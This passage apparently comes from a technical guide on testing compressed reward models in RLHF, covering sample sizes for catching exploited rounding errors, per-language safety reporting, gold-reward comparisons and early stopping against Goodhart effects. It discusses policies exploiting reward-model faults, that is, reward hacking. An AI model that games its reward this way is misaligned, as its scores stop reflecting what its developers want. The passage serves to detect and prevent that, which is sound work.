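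The most informative test is to score the trained policy's own answers with both versions of the reward model, as suggested earlier for detecting exploited rounding errors. This measures the average difference after optimisation directly, so the developer does not need to multiply the starting average by n or add a term for the KL divergence. A sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of the policy's answers. The sample should include answers from a policy trained with the weakest KL penalty the developer plans to use. Adding some of the policy's less likely answers, as in envelope sampling, would help reveal faults that further training might amplify.

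Developers should report safety results separately for each type of request and each language. If a language makes up only 2% of the test and half its pairs reverse, the overall figure changes by just one percentage point. Separate reporting takes more data. If a group has 300 pairs and none reverse, a developer can be 95% confident that its reversal rate is below 1%. Testing harmful and harmless requests in nine languages makes 18 groups, and being 95% confident about all of them at once takes about 590 pairs per group, or about 10,600 in total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* also advises setting a separate threshold for each safety category, because missing a harmful text does more harm in some categories than in others. Developers should set these thresholds again after compression, since scores may have shifted by different amounts in different categories.

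The original reward model can't serve as the gold standard for the last test, because the compressed version shares its mistakes. The developer needs human ratings or a strong judge from another model family, and ideally two training runs that differ only in the reward model's precision. Comparing the two policies at the same KL divergence would show whether the compressed model makes gold reward peak earlier. If the test is small, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. With 500 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 4.4 points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,400.

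A single measurement of gold reward at the end of training is not enough, because it may not show whether the reward is rising or falling. Khalaf and colleagues showed that in best-of-n, gold reward can also fall at first and recover later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) gives an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in gold reward in a simpler setting. For a language model, the practical equivalent is to measure gold reward at regular intervals and keep the checkpoint from before it started to fall.
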